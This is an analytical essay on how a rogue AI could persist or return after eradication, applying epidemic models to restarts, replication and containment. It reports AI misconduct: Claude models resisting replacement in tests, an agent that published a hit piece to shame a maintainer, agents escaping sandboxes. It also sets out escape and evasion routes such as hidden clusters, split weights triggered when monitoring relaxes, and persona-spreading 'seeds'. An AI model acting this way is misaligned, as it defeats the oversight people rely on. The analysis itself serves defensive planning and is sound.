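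*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts by the model's supporters on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent the most vocal users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 that made a specific demand, 11,613 asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access. Only 976 asked for long-term preservation, open weights or some other way to use the model independently. These counts are approximate because Wu used a language model to sort the posts and had not finished checking its accuracy. Petitions showed a similar gap: *Save GPT-4o*, which asked for the weights, had 472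 signatures in October, about a fiftieth as many as the petition for continued access.

Most supporters wanted OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o for them. Few would probably rent a GPU and install a model themselves, but one enthusiast with the weights could run the model on a server and let the others use it.

GPT-4o's weights have never been public, so admirers who wanted to keep it running could not do so themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that users were setting up their own versions, using GPT-4o, which was still available to programmers, to train them. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, promised guides to building replacements from open-weight models. A model trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers might sound like it, but running that model would not be a restart, because its weights would be different. If OpenAI had ever released GPT-4o's weights, somebody would very likely still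 be running them, just as volunteers reposted Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway withdrew it.

Serious accusations against GPT-4o did not end the campaign to keep it. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter users and endorse obviously dangerous decisions. Later that year several families sued the company, and seven further lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model planning it. GPT-4o was not a rogue AI, and many of its admirers might want nothing to do with one. But if a rogue AI had been a good companion to a few thousand people before it did harm elsewhere, some of them might keep a copy.

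### People who spread chatbot personas

Some users have already tried to keep a chatbot's character alive by copying text. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay based on hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes people who believed they had "awakened" a character in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many of them then spread one or both of two kinds of text:

- "Seeds" are prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. The essay's author tried a few on the newer GPT-5, and about half worked.
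- "Spores" are collections of text that define one particular character, so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users shared guides to making them that were detailed enough for people without technical skills.

CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that characters of this kind began directing some sort of project in about 30% of cases. Some users even published AI-written plans for a successor to human civilisation, although the essay calls these attempts very silly.

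A reader of the essay objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that if these users believed a conscious being was in trouble, posting strange text on its behalf was misguided altruism. The author replied that many of them also enjoyed how important the AI made them feel. The altruistic explanation is more worrying for eradication, because a person who thinks that deleting a file would kill somebody has a moral reason to hide a copy, and a fine or even a prison sentence might not deter them.

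Users of Soulmate, a companion app, faced a similar choice when it shut down. Lai cites research finding that some tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services, while others saw the companion as part of the app and mourned it as dead. People who believe a restart is impossible will not attempt one, even if it is possible.

Nobody knows how many people have spread seeds or spores, because the essay's author searched for cases rather than taking a sample. The activity declined noticeably in August 2025, probably because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, so withdrawing a model may help even when its characters can move to other models. The author still expects the characters to survive on open-weight models. The author has also been archiving encrypted spores and has offered to run the characters together in a community if somebody provides funding, which would be a deliberate restart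 done out of kindness.

### Researchers and guarded archives

Researchers routinely restart misbehaving models, as Anthropic did to investigate its models' break-ins. This is dangerous because a team studying a stored rogue AI could fail to isolate it, for example by unknowingly leaving an internet connection open, as happened in Anthropic's original tests.

In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic gives four reasons:

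- In tests, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse misbehaved to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement arrangements will make this less likely.
- Some users value a particular model even after a better one comes out.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

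The company also interviews models before retiring them. Claude Sonnet 3.6, the first it tried this with, was generally neutral about its retirement.

Some of these weights are still in use. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request. The company knows where the weights are and can switch the model off. Dormant copies kept this way remain under control, as does the smallpox virus stored in Atlanta. This access may also reduce the demand for private copies, since a subscriber who misses Opus 3 can still use it.

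Anthropic does not plan to do the same for every model, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models occasionally to satisfy any wish they might have to survive. Another thought this would cost almost as much as running them continuously. The first replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so an occasional run would need very little computing power unless the old software was hard to reinstall.

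The promise is harder to defend for a dangerous model. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* imagines that Anthropic has to shut down an AI because it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Outsiders might steal the stored weights, or the AI or a related model might smuggle them out. Häggström thinks keeping the weights could then be unacceptably reckless and that Anthropic should break its promise. The announcement makes no exception for such a case. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the same promise, considers it a good precedent but doubts that storing weights directly benefits the models much. If that doubt is right, the AI's welfare is a weak reason to keep a dangerous model's weights, and the main remaining reason is research.

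Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for its own lifetime "at minimum", but if it went bankrupt, somebody else would become responsible for the disks. The disks could also be forgotten, as the smallpox vials found in 2014 had been.

### Restarts by mistake

Somebody could also restart a rogue AI by accident, much as people in Pakistan apparently used the withdrawn polio vaccine. A company might restore an old backup, or a hobbyist might download a file called "Test model" and run it to see what it was. No accidental restart of a rogue AI is publicly known.

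People do run agents without knowing what the agents are doing. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

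The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and apologised. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* (2026), the operator ran OpenClaw on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched it between models from different companies. The operator called it a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to software projects by itself, and claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before it appeared. Nobody can check that claim, but it is plausible because the point of the experiment was to leave the agent alone. Someone equally inattentive could run a rogue AI for weeks before finding out.

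Accidental restarts are easier to prevent than deliberate ones, because the person isn't trying to get around the safeguard. Security software could compare a large file's hash with those of known rogue AIs before a program loads the file, and warn the user if it matches. This would miss altered copies, but most people who restore a backup have not altered it.

Programs can also load a model without a person deciding each time. Automated tests do this with OPT-125M, and AI agents did it in the Palisade experiments. No program is known to have restarted a rogue AI this way.

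### What a restart requires

Whatever the motive, a restart requires several things, and some are much easier to deny than others.

| Requirement | Who could watch or deny it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy, and its password if encrypted | Hosts of public files | Private disks and torrents |
| Knowledge that the copy exists | Search engines and hosts, by removing listings | Private chat groups, and people who already have the file |
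| Computing power | Companies that rent out GPUs | Hardware that the person already owns |
| Software to run the model | Nobody, in practice | Free programs that people have already saved |
| A scaffold and access to the internet | Internet providers and companies that provide the agent's accounts | An agent that does nothing unusual |

Cost is a fairly weak barrier to restarting a dormant copy. An 80-gigabyte GPU, which can run a 27-billion-parameter model, costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter would need about eight of these GPUs, which would cost $384 a day. That might deter someone who was only curious, but a criminal group could easily afford it, as could a few hundred admirers sharing the bill.

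Rented hardware is probably the best place to look for the largest models. Few people own eight data-centre GPUs, so most would have to rent them from a company that could check the customer's identity and scan for known files. But the scan would work only on unencrypted files, and the company would have to be willing to inspect its customers' data. Small models, however, can run on ordinary gaming computers, where no company could run these checks.

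Hosts need a list of hashes to find copies of a rogue AI, but if the authorities published the list, other people could use it to look for the files. The Civitai archivists, for example, let visitors search for banned models by hash. The authorities could instead give the list privately to large hosts and makers of security software, although a list that thousands of companies use is likely to leak eventually.

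Governments could also try to stop developers from publishing new weights, although existing copies would remain. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI called open release a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball said he might accept the extra risk from models at that level, but was surprised that China did. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban on open weights by September.

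Even after its weights are loaded, a dormant copy may accomplish nothing unless somebody also provides a scaffold, an internet connection, and instructions or notes that prompt it to act. An admirer who only wants to talk to the model might never provide these, but someone who wanted it to spread would. Outsiders might then detect nothing until the model tried to reach another computer.

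## How often a rogue AI would return, and what to aim for

A dormant copy that is restarted will not necessarily grow into a rogue AI population, because people may remove it before it spreads. Other threats have sometimes returned with little effect and sometimes spread worldwide from a single release.

| Case | What remained | How often it came back | Whether it then spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Two official stocks and some forgotten vials | Once since the last natural case | To one other person |
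| Yellow fever | Virus in forest monkeys | Continually | Yes in Luanda, but not in Brazil's cities |
| Guinea worm in Cameroon | Worms across the border in Chad | Health workers rediscovered it in 2019 | To hundreds of animals |
| Type 2 polio | Vaccine virus in people and refrigerators | About ten outbreaks a year | Usually to a few known cases, once to 578 |
| H1N1 influenza | Frozen samples, number unknown | Once, or a few times close together, in 20 years | Worldwide, for some 32 years |
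| Rinderpest | Samples in more than 40 laboratories in 2011 | Never | – |
| Witchweed in the Carolinas | Seed on under 1% of the original area | On four acres in the 2025 financial year | Little, as the infested area is still shrinking |
| Mirai | Public source code | At least 116 branches | Some reached millions of devices |
| PlugX | USB sticks, number unknown | Unknown | Still active after three years, R unknown |
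| Civitai's deepfake models | About a tenth of the deleted models, on one other site | Unknown | They cannot copy themselves |

Rinderpest and H1N1 both survived in laboratory freezers, but only H1N1 caused a pandemic. Type 2 polio came back far more often than H1N1, yet most of its outbreaks were small. So the amount that survives is a poor guide to the danger unless we also have some idea of how often it comes back and how well it spreads.

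The frequency of returns is the hardest of the three to estimate. Nobody knows how many freezers held H1N1, so one release in twenty years does not give a rate per sample. Poliovirus facilities have had roughly one known escape for every 300 years of operation, or 0.3% per facility per year. A forgotten disk is probably less risky than a working laboratory, but a criminal or an admirer might restart an AI on purpose.

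### The chance that a restart takes hold

Epidemiologists use a simple model, the *birth-death process*, to estimate whether a single infected traveller will start an epidemic, and it also works for a restarted copy. Each running copy eventually either makes another copy or is removed, and which happens first is random. If a copy makes R new ones on average before somebody removes it, the next event is a new copy with probability R/(1 + R) and a removal with probability 1/(1 + R).

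Let q be the chance that a copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. This happens if the removal comes first, or if the copy makes another and both of their lines die out:

q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q²

The two solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R. If R is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out. If R is above 1, it dies out with probability 1/R, so the chance of a lasting population is 1 − 1/R. That is 20% when R is 1.25, 50% when R is 2 and 75% when R is 4. Researchers used this formula during the West African Ebola epidemic to estimate the risk to Nigeria, and again early in the COVID-19 pandemic (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*).

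A rogue AI can return through a restart or through independent re-emergence, so the expected number of lasting returns per year is

(dormant copies × yearly restart chance × (1 − 1/R)) + (new releases × chance that one turns rogue × (1 − 1/R)).

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a rogue AI, so these numbers are only illustrative. If there are 1,000 dormant copies and each has a 0.1% chance of being restarted in any year, there is one restart a year on average. With an R of 1.25, one restart in five founds a lasting population, which gives 0.2 returns a year. If developers also release 20 capable open-weight models a year and each has a 2% chance of becoming the basis of a rogue AI, new releases add 20 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.08 returns a year.

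The total is 0.28 returns a year, or one every three and a half years. Destroying every old copy would still leave one return about every 12 years, and a 55% chance of at least one in any decade. Pushing R below 1 would prevent returns by either route. Small outbreaks would continue at 1.4 a year, but at an R of 0.8 each would involve five copies on average before dying out.

The best way to reduce returns depends heavily on where R starts:

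| Action | Returns per year if R starts at 1.25 | Returns per year if R starts at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Delete half the dormant copies | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Delete all the dormant copies | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Halve the number of new releases | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Cut R by 10% | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| Cut R by 25% | 0 | 0.93 |

When R is just above 1, cutting it by 10% prevents more returns than deleting half the copies. When R is 4, the same cut has almost no effect, and deleting copies is much more useful. Defenders who don't know R therefore can't be sure which to prioritize.

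The example also gives old and new models the same R, although an old model's R may fall with age. If R fell below 1 for stored copies but rose to 2 for new models, restarts would no longer cause returns, so deleting old copies would prevent none. New releases alone would cause 0.2 returns a year.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats copies as if they spread and disappeared independently. For n initial cases, Thompson and colleagues give the chance of a lasting outbreak as 1 − (1/R)ⁿ. If somebody started ten copies at once with an R of 1.25, the chance of a lasting population would be 89%, compared with 20% for a single copy. A criminal group with a few thousand dollars could easily rent ten GPUs for a week.

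Restarts may also be more likely at particular times. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program finds signs that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the model and gives it a prewritten prompt. Such a system might run very slowly. Its yearly chance of restarting would be close to zero while people were looking for it and close to one soon after they stopped.

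If copies work together, R may depend on how many there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, split growth into three factors: the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and the share of agents lost in the meantime. For agents that work alone, R is the product of the first two divided by the third. If agents pool their discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so R rises with population size.

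In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so its R is 0.5 and it shrinks. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the population grows only if it has more than about 463 agents. Ecologists call this a strong *Allee effect*, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

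If AI agents behave like this, a single restarted copy is less dangerous than the simple formula implies, while several hundred restarted together are more dangerous. Defenders would also not have to catch every running copy, since a population pushed below the threshold would decline by itself. But the threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. If each doubling reduced failures by 4.7% instead of 2.4%, the threshold would fall from 463 agents to 86.

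Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast, and nobody has observed such a takeoff. They assume that defenders remove the same share of a large population as of a small one, although a large one may be easier to notice. OpenAI's published data on how well groups of agents handle hacking-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

Agents might also recruit other agents without copying any weights. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models rogue behaviour that spreads when one running agent passes text to another, much as OpenAI's agents drew one another into the attack on Hugging Face. It points out that agents running the same model version may fail together, so their risks are not independent.

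R also varies from place to place, and a low average can hide places where it is above 1. If nine restarts in ten happen where R is 0.5 and the tenth happens where it is 2, 5% of restarts would found a lasting population, even though the average of 0.65 suggests that none could. That population could keep sending copies into better-defended places, as monkeys keep giving people yellow fever. *Reducing transmission in multiple settings is required to eliminate the risk* modelled Ebola and similarly concluded that lowering transmission in one setting is not enough if the disease can still spread in another.

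An outbreak that dies out can still do a lot of harm. Plague killed around 250 of the 350 villagers of Eyam in England in 1665 and 1666, although, judging from models, no more than about 30 were ever infected at once. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance whether to judge an outbreak's severity by its peak number of cases, its total number of cases or its duration. A rogue AI that never had more than 30 running copies could do serious damage if one of them got into a hospital's network.

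### Containing a rogue AI without destroying it

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue AI into containment and neutralisation. A contained AI may still exist but can no longer act freely, and society can begin to recover at this stage. But Gruetzemacher wants the authorities to neutralise the AI before they lift the restrictions.

The containment measures range from isolating a single data centre to cutting off power. As a rough rule, each is worth using only when the AI would otherwise do more damage than the measure itself.

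Emergency measures hold R below 1, and lifting them is dangerous if R then rises above 1 again. Neutralisation could therefore mean finding the remaining copies, or changing conditions so that R stays below 1 without the emergency measures. Gruetzemacher's most drastic suggestion, replacing the network and computing equipment altogether, is partly of the second kind. Patching would be far cheaper, but engineers deliver most patches over the internet, which a severe containment measure might have switched off.

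In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that the most extreme measures would work at all. The paper covers three options that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide.

The first is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding can reduce the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be similarly protected. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

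Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very difficult. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- The large networks that carry most international traffic could stop announcing routes to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are foreign.
- The 12 organisations that run the root of the internet's address book could switch it off. Nine are American. But other computers keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could connect by numerical address without any lookup.
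- Engineers could physically disconnect the busiest exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter restrained enough to stay under human control might lose to an unrestrained opponent, although the hunter could have whole data centres to use. Gruetzemacher suggests keeping such tools for neutralisation, because they would act too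 slowly to contain a crisis.

Vermeer's conclusion applies only to these three options. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and expects coordinated action to be more effective if governments plan it beforehand.

Simulated crises have been discouraging too. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of an exercise in which players advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many players thought the AI had spread so far that an effective response might be almost impossible. In another exercise, which a participant describes in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, the players had servers unplugged around the world, but a proper lockdown took months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. The designers of an exercise decide how capable the AI is and how far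 it has spread, so these results mainly show how unprepared the players felt.

### Hiding and paying for computing power

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), METR considered agents that spread across hidden clusters of computers, and judged that shutting down all the clusters would be impractical. If every cluster had its own accounts and security, finding one would not lead investigators to the next. In terms of the calculation, METR expected defenders to remove copies too slowly to bring R below 1.

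A month earlier, the security researcher Chris Rohlf had been much more sceptical. In *AI Replication* (2024), he called the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term". An AI would need either to break into computers in real time, which no model could do at the time, or to earn and manage its own money.

Rohlf's doubts were more about skill than economics. Rohlf thought freelance writing, programming and rewards for reporting software flaws would probably bring in more than enough to keep an AI running, though not enough to train a new one. A single reward for a serious flaw might pay for several months of computing. Crime would pay far better (Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million), but it would also attract the police.

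Rohlf also explained why worms had become less common since the 2000s. Owners patched their computers sooner, security companies got better at detecting and disrupting outbreaks, and the computers on the internet became more varied. Spies and criminals also preferred to use valuable software flaws quietly. Most of these changes would lower the R of an AI that spread by breaking into computers. Rohlf also expected AI to help defenders more than attackers.

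The two arguments are compatible, because METR asked what would happen once agents could support themselves, while Rohlf doubted they would get there soon. Later evidence has considerably weakened Rohlf's argument about skill. By 2026 the Toronto worm could work out a separate attack for each machine, and an open-weight model had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI's agents also used exposed logins to enter at least four public services on their way to Hugging Face. But Rohlf was right that an agent escaping its own test environment was the more immediate concern.

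There is less evidence about money. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent's expected income would have to cover the cost of running the model, storage and transaction fees. The agent would also depend on cryptocurrency, because it can't open a bank account without a legal identity. No agent is publicly known to have met these conditions for long while people were trying to shut it down.

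METR's prediction about hidden clusters is also untested. Smaller models have made hiding easier, because a single machine attracts less attention than a cluster. A 27-billion-parameter model that can copy itself in a laboratory needs only one data-centre GPU. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped when their runs ended, so they don't show how long a population could hide. A hidden population would also have to earn money to keep running, and each job, payment or fraud would give investigators another chance to find it.

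### What each measure would change

The proposed measures act on different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | What it lowers | Does it help against new models? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on releases | The number of new releases, or the chance that one turns rogue | Yes | Models already released, and developers who do not comply |
| Removal from hosting sites | The number of copies within easy reach, and so the chance of a restart | Only after their release | Private disks and torrents |
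| Oversight of computing power | The chance of a restart, and how many copies a success adds | Yes | Hardware that people already own |
| Patching | The chance that a break-in succeeds | Yes | Devices that never receive updates, and fraud |
| Fast response | The time each copy has to spread | Yes | Copies that nobody detects, and countries that refuse to act |

Limiting releases and removing copies from hosting sites reduce the number of attempts. Patching and fast response reduce R, and oversight of computing power can reduce both. Limiting releases and removing copies can make returns rarer, but can't stop them as long as some copies and new releases remain. Patching, fast response and oversight can stop returns if together they bring R below 1 everywhere.

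A replicating AI would have "no single off switch", as Air and colleagues warn, but defenders can still win if they remove copies faster than the copies multiply. Suppose each copy makes one attempt a day to spread, one attempt in twenty succeeds and adds one copy, and defenders remove 4% of the copies each day. A copy then lasts 25 days on average, and R, the average number of new copies it makes in that time, is 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25, so the number of copies grows. If defenders removed 6% a day, a copy would last about 17 days and R would fall to 0.83, so the number of copies would shrink.

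But they first have to notice the copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that in tests with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring for sabotage missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially for the test, but it was monitoring its own systems, and a rogue AI on strangers' computers would be harder to monitor. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

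Oversight of computing power could go further than checking who rents GPUs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid licence, according to Axios. If the authorities could refuse to renew the licences of chips running a rogue AI, they would not need to find the machines. Versions of the technology exist, but it would have to become much harder to circumvent, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require it. Chips sold without the mechanism would keep working for years.

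The effects of measures that lower R also multiply. Starting from an R of 2, patching that makes break-ins 30% less successful brings it to 1.4. Oversight that reduces the copies added per success by 20% brings it to 1.12, and removing copies 25% faster brings it to 0.9. None of the three alone would have brought R below 1. Patching and fast response also protect against human criminals, so they are worth paying for even if no rogue AI ever appears.

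Bringing R below 1 and keeping it there is therefore a more practical aim than deleting every copy, but defenders may have to do it again when a new model is released. If a new model were twice as good at spreading, R would go from 0.9 back up to 1.8. Until defenders caught up, each rogue AI based on that model would have a 44% chance of founding a lasting population.
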